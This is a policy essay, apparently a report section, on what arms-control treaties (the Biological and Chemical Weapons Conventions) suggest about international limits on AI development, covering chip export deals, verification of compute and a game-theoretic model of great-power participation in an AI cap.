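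The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a programme but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on members' own reports.

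While the programme ran, Soviet membership was worth very little to the other members and may have given them false reassurance. The treaty became more useful after the defection, because Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep a promise it had already made. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia let British and American teams visit some civilian sites. The visits soon stopped, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

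Like the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. South Africa, a member since 1975, ran a smaller programme than the Soviet one in the 1980s. Iraq signed in 1972 but later filled bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It ratified only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War.

### Why most states did without germ weapons

Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) never tried to build biological weapons, but many would probably have abstained without the treaty. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before the treaty opened. *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999) cites the BWC as a case in which states agreed that a weapon had little or no military use and gave it up before it could threaten them.

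Ramesh Thakur explains in the introduction to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru 2006) that chemical agents decay quickly and that rain, sun and wind affect them. They are cheaper and easier to produce than nuclear weapons, but not necessarily easier to turn into something an army can use. The germ is the cheap part of a biological weapon, so making a usable one was always somewhat harder than it looked. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet nobody is known to have fallen ill when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993.

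The Soviet programme, by contrast, employed tens of thousands of people, which is evidence that the government considered the weapon useful. The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive. Zanders and French observe that the closer a treaty comes to universal membership, the more a single state can gain over its neighbours by cheating.

Thakur gives more credit to stigma and infers from the secrecy of chemical and biological programmes that they bring a government no prestige. That is plausible, but a government breaking a treaty has reason to hide it whether or not it feels ashamed.

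Low military value probably explains more of the restraint on biological weapons than the BWC does. If so, the treaty gives little reason to expect similar restraint with AI, which armies and companies already find useful every day. This explanation also suggests that the treaty will come under strain if advances in biology make the weapons more practical, as many analysts expected in 1999, according to Zanders and French.

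Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add verification, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol, partly because it feared inspectors would expose companies' secrets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group had five negotiating days left in September 2026 to finish four years of talks on verification and six other subjects, before a review conference in 2027. In one of the hardest disputes, some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and expertise, while others insisted on their right to refuse dangerous sales.

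### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical factories. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive body can stop it. No member had demanded one by mid-2005, according to a chapter by Keith Wilson, an OPCW official, in Thakur and Haru.

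States did destroy weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia inherited some 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent from the Soviet Union, and in 2017 it finished destroying what it had declared. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. India admitted having chemical weapons when it joined and then destroyed them.

The timing had a lot to do with how armies had come to see these weapons. Around 1950, American planners wanted nerve gas to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies, so they would have been worse off if both sides had given it up. By the 1980s, according to Zanders and French, the American stockpile existed mainly to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, and both sides could give up the weapon without losing anything else. They call this condition *functional equivalence*. AI is far from meeting it, because governments want AI for much more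 than matching a rival's.

States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has strict inspections, faster than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has none. By July 2005 the CWC had 170 members after eight years in force, while the BWC had 153 after thirty. This fits Kaplow's argument that states prefer to join treaties that look effective. The comparison somewhat overstates the appeal of inspections, because the CWC opened for signature after the Cold War and staff at its implementing body, the OPCW, recruited members.

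### Whether the trade rule brought states in

The CWC also penalises outsiders by restricting their trade in dangerous chemicals, which it sorts into three schedules. Members may not sell outsiders anything on Schedule 1, which consists of chemical weapons and a few closely related chemicals. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and since 29 April 2000 members have been allowed to trade these only with one another. Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, to an outsider that certifies a peaceful use. Governments write these rules into their own law, as in the American regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*.

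If the Schedule 2 ban had led many states to join, membership should have jumped around the time the ban began. The membership figures come from Wilson's yearly totals.

| Year | New members |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 38 |
| 1998 | 16 |
| 1999 | 8 |
| 2000 | 12 |
| 2001 | 4 |
| 2002 | 3 |
| 2003 | 10 |
| 2004 | 9 |

The number of states joining rose slightly in 2000, which is consistent with a handful joining to avoid the trade ban. But it rose almost as much in 2003, when there was no new trade penalty to explain it. By then the OPCW was sending officials to countries that had not joined, and nine of the 17 it visited between 2003 and 2005 had become members by July 2005. Many latecomers were small states such as Palau and Tonga, which had no objection to the treaty and mostly needed help with the paperwork.

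The best evidence for the trade rule comes from the United States, which had led the negotiations but still needed its Senate's consent to join. The Congressional Record (1997) for 23 April, the day before the vote, cites a 1996 warning from the heads of 53 large chemical companies that they could lose their standing as the world's preferred supplier if the country stayed out. Industry estimated the loss at $600 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* explains that restrictions intended for rogue states would then have applied to American firms. Even an opponent of the treaty, writing in the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, agreed that exporters would face stricter limits if the Senate refused.

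The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the 67 it needed. Eight senators changing sides would have defeated it, so industry may well have made the difference, though we can't tell from the companies' warnings how many votes they changed. The $600 million was only 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports. Companies had also helped to write the treaty, which gave them another reason to support it. Their chief lobbyist, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had at first worried about its secrets, then worked on the inspection rules and tested them repeatedly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

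Elsewhere the rule seems to have worked on states that traded in chemicals and faced little danger. Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia traded chemicals on the second and third lists, and they ratified even though the Arab League had asked its members to wait for Israeli concessions. Zanders and French infer that they wanted to protect this trade. South Africa had similar interests. Trade made no visible difference in the countries closest to the Arab-Israeli conflict. Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria had all refused even to sign by May 1998. The inference about motives is based on which states joined and what they traded, not on records of the governments' reasoning.

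A trade rule also gets stronger as members join. By 2005 the CWC's members had 98% of the world's chemical industry, so an outsider had almost nobody else to buy from. The treaty could threaten American exporters because it could take effect without the United States, once any 65 states had ratified it. An AI agreement could not pressure the United States in this way, because the other members would have few advanced chips to withhold. It could pressure a middle power whose companies feared losing their suppliers. Those companies would be more likely to lobby for joining if they helped write the inspection rules, as the chemical industry did.

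### Syria, Russia and the last four outsiders

Three of the four Arab states that Zanders and French found trade had not persuaded joined later, each after war or the threat of it. Libya joined in 2004 as part of its disarmament deal, and Iraq in 2009 under the government that followed the American invasion. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia brokered a deal in which President Bashar al-Assad gave up his chemical weapons to avoid them.

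By mid-2014 other countries had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. But Assad's forces kept attacking with chlorine and sarin, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect him. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which had little effect on Assad. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors to finish the job. Syria regained its voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In September the authorities destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of this kind since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, describes weapons that the old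 government had never declared.

Inspections in Syria removed most of a large arsenal but could not find the rest while the government was hiding it. That was still far better than the BWC's result with the Soviet Union. If Assad had kept all 1,300 tonnes, he could have killed many more people.

A treaty member can destroy its declared chemical weapons and still be able to poison individuals. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and Britain holds it responsible for a nerve-agent attack on a former Russian spy in England the next year. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven scientists and two laboratories over that poison and the one believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A laboratory can make the tiny amount of nerve agent needed to poison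 one person, and inspectors who look for arsenals have little chance of finding it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members by 2024, and the OPCW counts four countries outside it. Israel signed but has not ratified, citing dangers in its region. Egypt refuses to join while Israel has nuclear weapons. North Korea told the European Union in 2003 that it supported the treaty's aims but would not join in the current circumstances, and it seems to have feared that others would misuse challenge inspections. South Sudan, the fourth, is also outside the NPT. The other three have powerful enemies, and a ban on buying certain chemicals matters little to them.

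### Telling military from civilian use

States accepted inspectors for nuclear and chemical plants but not for biological ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer an explanation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every military technology overlaps with civilian technology, so they ask what kind of overlap makes an agreement hard.

Their first scale is *distinguishability*, how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, members need inspectors to detect cheating. The second scale is *integration*, how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments resist inspections. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for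 technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, where any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating also reveals too much.

The study tests the idea on 24 technologies, and the history of long-range rockets fits it well. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed because the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads on the same boosters and would not allow the inspections needed to tell the two uses apart. By the early 1970s Soviet military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

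Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armies and companies depended on satellites. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the dead zone, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty that limits any of them.

| Technology | Telling forbidden from peaceful work | Integration | Agreement |
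|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Hard | Low in armies, high in industry | Inspections with protection for trade secrets |
| Biological, since the 1950s | Hard | High | A ban without inspections |
| AI | Hard | High and rising | None yet |

Five technologies are a small sample, and the two researchers rated them knowing which talks had failed. The theory also leaves out how much governments want the weapon. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention accepted a ban they could not verify partly because they expected to lose little.

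Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike, and that governments will not let inspectors examine algorithms that run through their armed forces and economies. They suggest regulating what states do with AI, because other states can observe the effects. They acknowledge that members could then respond only after the damage is done. That could be too late with a system that might escape control.

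Their prediction applies most clearly to a treaty that bans military AI and permits the rest. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead ban any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have to determine how much computation had gone into a model, not whether it was for a hospital or an army. This would make forbidden work easier to recognise, but members would have to give up large civilian training runs too, which is a heavy burden. The problem of integration remains, because the same data centres serve banks, ministries and intelligence agencies. The ban also does not settle how much exposure the leading powers would tolerate.

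### What inspectors could and could not see

Electricity use helps explain why large clusters are easier to find than small ones. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and an average American home uses about 1.2. The table applies these figures to the cluster sizes used earlier.

| Linked H100s | Power | Equivalent in American homes | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
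|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 120,000 | 3 hours |
| 12,800 | 18 megawatts | 15,000 | 22 hours |
| 128 | 180 kilowatts | 150 | 3 months |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 19 | 2 years |

The first two need their own power connections and large cooling plants, which can be identified from satellite images and by electricity companies. The third uses about as much power as a large supermarket, and the last would fit in an office building. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a given run will become even less visible.

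A power meter shows that chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors need evidence from inside the facility, for instance the traffic between machines. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, whereas a model serving customers usually needs only small groups of chips that work independently of each other. Members could therefore measure the traffic between groups without reading the data, which would expose less than inspecting the software. A member could try to cheat by disguising the traffic or splitting a run among several sites, but either would slow the training down.

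Inspectors would miss small runs mainly because so many sites could host them. Suppose a country has 50 sites big enough for 12,800 chips and 20,000 that could hold 128, and inspectors can make 50 visits in three months. They could visit every large site during a three-month run, but the same number of visits to small sites would give them a one-in-400 chance of finding a run at one of them. Tips and records of chip sales would improve those odds, as customs and intelligence work did against some nuclear programmes.

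Research ideas leave even less physical evidence. A better training method can be a few pages of code, and the people who devise it work on the same computers as everybody else. The Soviet biological weapons programme had factories, test ranges and a fatal accident, yet the outside world did not understand it until a defector described it 14 years after the treaty took effect. A team of thirty AI researchers would be harder to notice and would have fewer potential defectors.

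### Which limits this leaves

*Testing and incident reporting* requires no inspectors, so almost any state could take part. As under the Biological Weapons Convention, nearly every state would probably join, honest governments would gain some information, and governments with something to hide would leave it out of their reports. Such an agreement could spread good practice but could not reassure a state that feared another state had a secret programme.

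States could supervise large computing clusters with a system like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which combines declared sites, routine inspections and limits on trade with non-members. This would probably catch a forbidden training run that needed thousands of chips. It would miss small projects, just as the convention's inspectors miss small amounts of poison. A few grams of nerve agent cannot win a war, but missing small AI projects will matter more as training gets cheaper, because a small cluster will be able to do what now takes thousands of chips.

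A *cap or halt* is feasible only where it can be supervised, which for now means the largest training runs. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft would rest on trust, like the Biological Weapons Convention. They would still stop much open work, because universities, public companies and funding agencies mostly obey the law. But if one government continued the research in secret, it would be the only one still making training cheaper, and each improvement would let it do more with a cluster too small for inspectors to find.

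## What governments have accepted in return for AI chips and models

The best AI chips come from a small group of countries, nearly all of them close partners of the United States. Several writers have proposed that these countries agree to sell only to states that limit their own AI development. The concessions governments have made for chips and models since 2023 are better evidence of what they would accept than these proposals are.

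### Plans to sell chips only to regulated states

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. The suppliers would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore start the agreement without waiting for the rest.

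Members would have to regulate frontier AI at home to the standards of a new agency similar to the IAEA. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run, assess its dangers, protect the finished model from theft and share the results of safety tests. Regulators could eventually block a run or a release. Members would also track their chips. A state could not import the newest AI chips in large quantities until the agency found it compliant. Only about one chip in 400,000 would be restricted, and everyone could still buy ordinary chips.

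Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. First, every advanced chip gets an identity number, and six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report each transfer to a registry. Second, sellers record who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. Third, manufacturers build controls into the chips. One control would confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the sender. Another control would stop a chip from working unless its owner kept renewing a digital licence. In the fourth phase, members begin to withhold chips from states that refuse the safeguards.

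A state that lost access would keep the chips it already had. Belfield thinks the threat would still work, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within months or years. That is true while the frontier keeps moving, but the threat would weaken if a cap froze it. A state with 12,800 H100s could still perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and better algorithms would let it do more with those operations every year. Renewable licences would solve the problem, but only for chips built with that feature. Belfield also accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, as they since have.

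*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify each country's AI regulation, much as one does for civil aviation. According to a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, member countries would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries and might also stop selling them chips. An uncertified country could get around a chip embargo by finding another supplier, but the import ban would still deprive it of customers in member countries. The scheme doesn't cover military and intelligence systems.

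*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the countries that gain most from AI share the benefits with poorer members of the scheme, for example through cash or cheap access to models, to compensate them for accepting regulation. A state that broke the rules could lose access to both chips and models. O'Keefe warns that such a state must not be able to keep the chips and trained models it had received, and says the scheme may have to compete with Chinese aid that has fewer conditions.

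### The chip quotas that never took effect

A supplier of AI chips and models can ask a buyer to take its side against a rival, to guard them against theft and resale, or to restrict what it builds with them. Only the last condition limits AI development, and deals have almost never included it.

The closest any supplier came was an American rule of 13 January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it divided countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained cut off. Most countries were in between and could each buy about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, a quota a government could double by bringing its technology security into line with American policy. The law firm Steptoe says the rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final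 Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule also set security requirements for storing the chips.

Even this rule would have restrained AI development only loosely. A country with 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days, so the quota would have limited how far beyond that scale the country could go and how many people it could serve.

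The quotas were never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged American diplomacy. CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington, says the rule had angered allies and partners, and describes the new policy as promoting American AI abroad rather than mainly restricting it. Governments that had hurried to meet the rule's conditions did no better than those that had ignored it, so the next time a supplier announces limits, some buyers will reasonably wait to see whether they last.

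### What the Emirates gave up

The United Arab Emirates made the clearest concession. Its leading AI company, G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and invested in Chinese technology firms. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced chips to the Emirates. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Early in 2024 its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed a binding security agreement they had worked out with both governments.

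The United Arab Emirates made concessions faster than it received chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to guard more tightly against the diversion of chips and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was getting. Press reports said that the country might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati AI company G42. In November the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 for G42, about a third of its reported annual share, with strict security and reporting requirements. It approved the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on similar terms.

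This is stronger evidence that inducements work than the Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium, because the Emirates had no enrichment programme to give up. It did have Chinese suppliers and investments, and it gave them up nearly two years before that approval, so the United States delivered its side late.

None of these published conditions restricted which models the Emirates could train. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model. The deal increased the country's capacity for AI development and made it more dependent on American suppliers. It shows that a government will change partners for chips, but not whether the same government would give up a capability for them, since nobody asked it to.

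Malaysia accepted a narrower condition in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips. Washington suspected at the time that some chips were reaching China through the country. Malaysia gave up some freedom to trade and took on the work of policing its ports, without any published American promise in return. The permit rule protected its access to the chips and did not limit how they could be used.

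The United States has not kept its chips scarce enough to demand much in return for them. In December 2025 it was prepared to license some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. An American official said the administration had "struck the right balance", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. A middle power would struggle to see why it should accept inspectors in return for chips that America's main rival could buy under licence.

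### Pax Silica and the model embargo

The same official was announcing Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplying chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven countries that signed the group's declaration at the launch and 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

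Signatories to the *Pax Silica Declaration* formally give up little. The declaration is not binding, and it commits them in general terms to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. In return, they get a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration does not limit AI development.

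By contrast, a companion statement that thirty-five countries signed in Washington on 25 June 2026, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports "pro-innovation regulation" that helps companies to test, deploy and scale AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the signing ceremony that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In 2026 the United States was therefore using access partly to discourage regulation, although Belfield and O'Keefe had imagined that it would use access to spread regulation.

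The promise of access had already failed when those 35 countries signed. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic then shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order made no exception for members of Pax Silica. DW reports that the order ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

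The interruption was short, but a hospital or tax office that relied on the models would have had no warning. No foreign government had broken a promise, so none could have prevented the cutoff by behaving better. An access guarantee works only if a state that complies is safer from a cutoff than one that doesn't. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage to the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when those leaks led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology. Kerry also reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. Many of these must have begun before the embargo, but it gave their supporters a good argument for continuing.

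### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, shows how much governments wanted a capability they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing, at first only to American organisations. Foreign diplomats complained to Kerry about this. Britain's AI Security Institute soon tested the model, while Germany's cybersecurity agency talked with Anthropic but got no access, according to The Decoder.

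A think tank with ties to the Chinese government also asked for access, and Anthropic refused, according to Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that they included the Japanese government and several Japanese banks. Business Today (2026) cites a Financial Times list that also includes India, South Korea, Australia, Canada and eight European countries, and reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency took part.

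None of these governments is publicly known to have accepted a limit on its own AI in exchange for access. Most were American allies or partners, and Anthropic's condition was about security, since it was choosing defenders it trusted with a dangerous tool. Access was also not guaranteed to continue. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let Britain's institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though it gave similar American organisations access. Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and had tested the first Mythos model within weeks of its announcement.

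Anyone who wanted to trade such access for a treaty commitment would have to act quickly. Within five months, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 offered strong abilities of the same kind, so a government that had refused the terms could then download a substitute. Withholding a finished model also does not stop its developer from training the next one. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes this point about American policy as a whole, which controlled who used the models without slowing the development of more advanced ones.

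### China as a second supplier

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the signing in Washington, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards.

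China's offer suits governments that mainly want to use AI. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) describes how President Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American influence, and how China offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. According to Brookings, a consultation before another international meeting that summer drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that offers like China's appeal to governments. Access is therefore a good reward to offer them, but many will prefer whichever supplier attaches the fewest limits.

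Kazakhstan signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration in June and the Chinese-led WAICO agreement in July, and is the only country known to belong to both. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that American suppliers are its most important source of chips. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200s, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American licence. It now plans a $10 billion data-centre site with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

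In August the US State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement to choose between the two groups. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. It leaked before anyone had confirmed that the department would send it. The draft does not seem to have deterred Kazakhstan. On 2 October its state telecoms company signed an initial agreement for a data centre with the American developer Firebird, and in November *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still presented the two partnerships as an asset. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need, so other countries might not get the same tolerance.

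A second supplier weakens rewards as well as threats. Suppose American technology is worth 10 a year to a government, and China offers technology worth 7 a year without any limit on AI. A government that has to choose between them will accept an American limit only if complying would lose it less than 3 a year.

The example also shows that demanding loyalty leaves less room to demand limits on AI. If the United States makes a government give up Chinese technology worth 7, the deal leaves that government only 3 better off, and it would refuse any limit that set it back by more than that. G42's break with Huawei was a concession of this kind. The United States could have asked for less distance from China and more restraint in AI development, but it was competing with China and wanted the distance.

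China can offer other governments a substitute for American models much more easily than for American chips. Its best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading closed ones in December 2026, so a ministry that wants a capable model for translation or tax records hardly needs American permission. A government that wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Kazakhstan still turned to Nvidia for them after joining the Chinese organisation. A chip embargo would therefore put the most pressure on the states a cap is meant to restrain, at least until Chinese chipmakers can supply them. Those states also value what a cap would forbid, so they would ask for more in return.

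Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government was also weighing limits on overseas access to the country's leading models, according to The Next Web. If it adopted them, it could attach conditions to access, as the United States does. A country that had built its services on Chinese models could then lose access, as Anthropic's customers did in June, although it could keep running any weights it had already downloaded.

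## Whether the United States and China would bind themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union together enforced the NPT on other countries, while keeping their own weapons and giving up only the freedom to pass them on. An AI cap written by the United States and China would restrict them first. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that took effect tomorrow would cancel the next models of a few American and Chinese companies and change nothing in countries like Nepal. The large number of countries in the NPT is therefore poor evidence about whether the United States and China would sign a cap. Agreements in which great powers limited their own forces are a better comparison, but there have been few of them.

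### When the leader would join

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model the decision as a game between two powers. They mainly ask whether an agreement would survive once both had signed, but they apply the same reasoning to joining.

Life under the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe, is worth *U*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as losing control of AI or a war between the powers. Let *d* be the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and *w* a state's chance of winning if it does not. A state that stays out has to avoid catastrophe and then win, so it expects

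*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w*.

It joins if this is less than 1.

In their example, Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning, *U*, at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, *d*, at 10%. The race is then worth 1.35 × *w*, where *w* is a state's chance of winning, and a state joins if that chance is below 74%. A leader with an 80% chance expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, compared with 1 from joining, so it narrowly prefers to stay out. Aarne and Petrie write correctly that such a leader might still join given plausible values, but it would not join under their example values. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if it valued winning at less than 1.39. The follower, with a 20% chance, expects only 0.27 from the race and strongly prefers to join.

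The result depends mostly on *U*. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put *U* between 2 and 10, depending on how much it expected to have under the agreement. One that cared mainly about keeping its present position would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between these attitudes and did not base it on any measurement. The table shows how likely a state would have to consider catastrophe before it joined.

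| Value of winning (*U*) | Leader with an 80% chance | Rival with an even chance | Follower with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | Joins at any risk | Joins at any risk |
| 2 | 38% | Joins at any risk above zero | Joins at any risk |
| 3 | 58% | 33% | Joins at any risk |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | Joins at any risk above zero |
| 10 | 88% | 80% | 50% |

The 10% risk is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the future in general. A leader that valued winning at 2 would need to believe the risk was nearly four times as high as theirs to sign. Two officials who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about signing if one of them values winning more.

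Above a certain risk, no lead is large enough to justify racing. The condition for joining puts that point at *d* = 1 − 1/*U*, or 33% when *U* is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/*U*, which would be 67%.)

Their other assumptions have less effect on the leader's decision. They concede that a government would rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 0.5, the risk at which the leader joins would rise from 17% to 23%.

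The model also treats the agreement as perfectly safe, and this becomes a bigger problem as training gets cheaper. A third country might train the dangerous system anyway, or a member might do it in secret. If signing still left a 10% chance of catastrophe, cooperation would be worth 0.9 instead of 1, and the leader would join only if it thought racing carried more than a 25% risk of catastrophe. Cheaper training therefore weakens the leaders' own reason to sign and gives other states a way around the limit.

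Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could win over a reluctant leader with concessions. In their example, the leader needs only 0.08 more than an equal agreement offers, and the follower gains 0.73 by joining, so the follower could make up the difference and still benefit. China, for instance, might accept a smaller share of the permitted chips. If the two sides could trade benefits freely, both would do better under some deal than by racing whenever *U* × (1 − *d*) was below 2, whichever was ahead. A lead would then affect the terms of a deal more than whether one was possible. In practice, few benefits can be traded that freely, and the leader would want concessions that the follower couldn't later take back.

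### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

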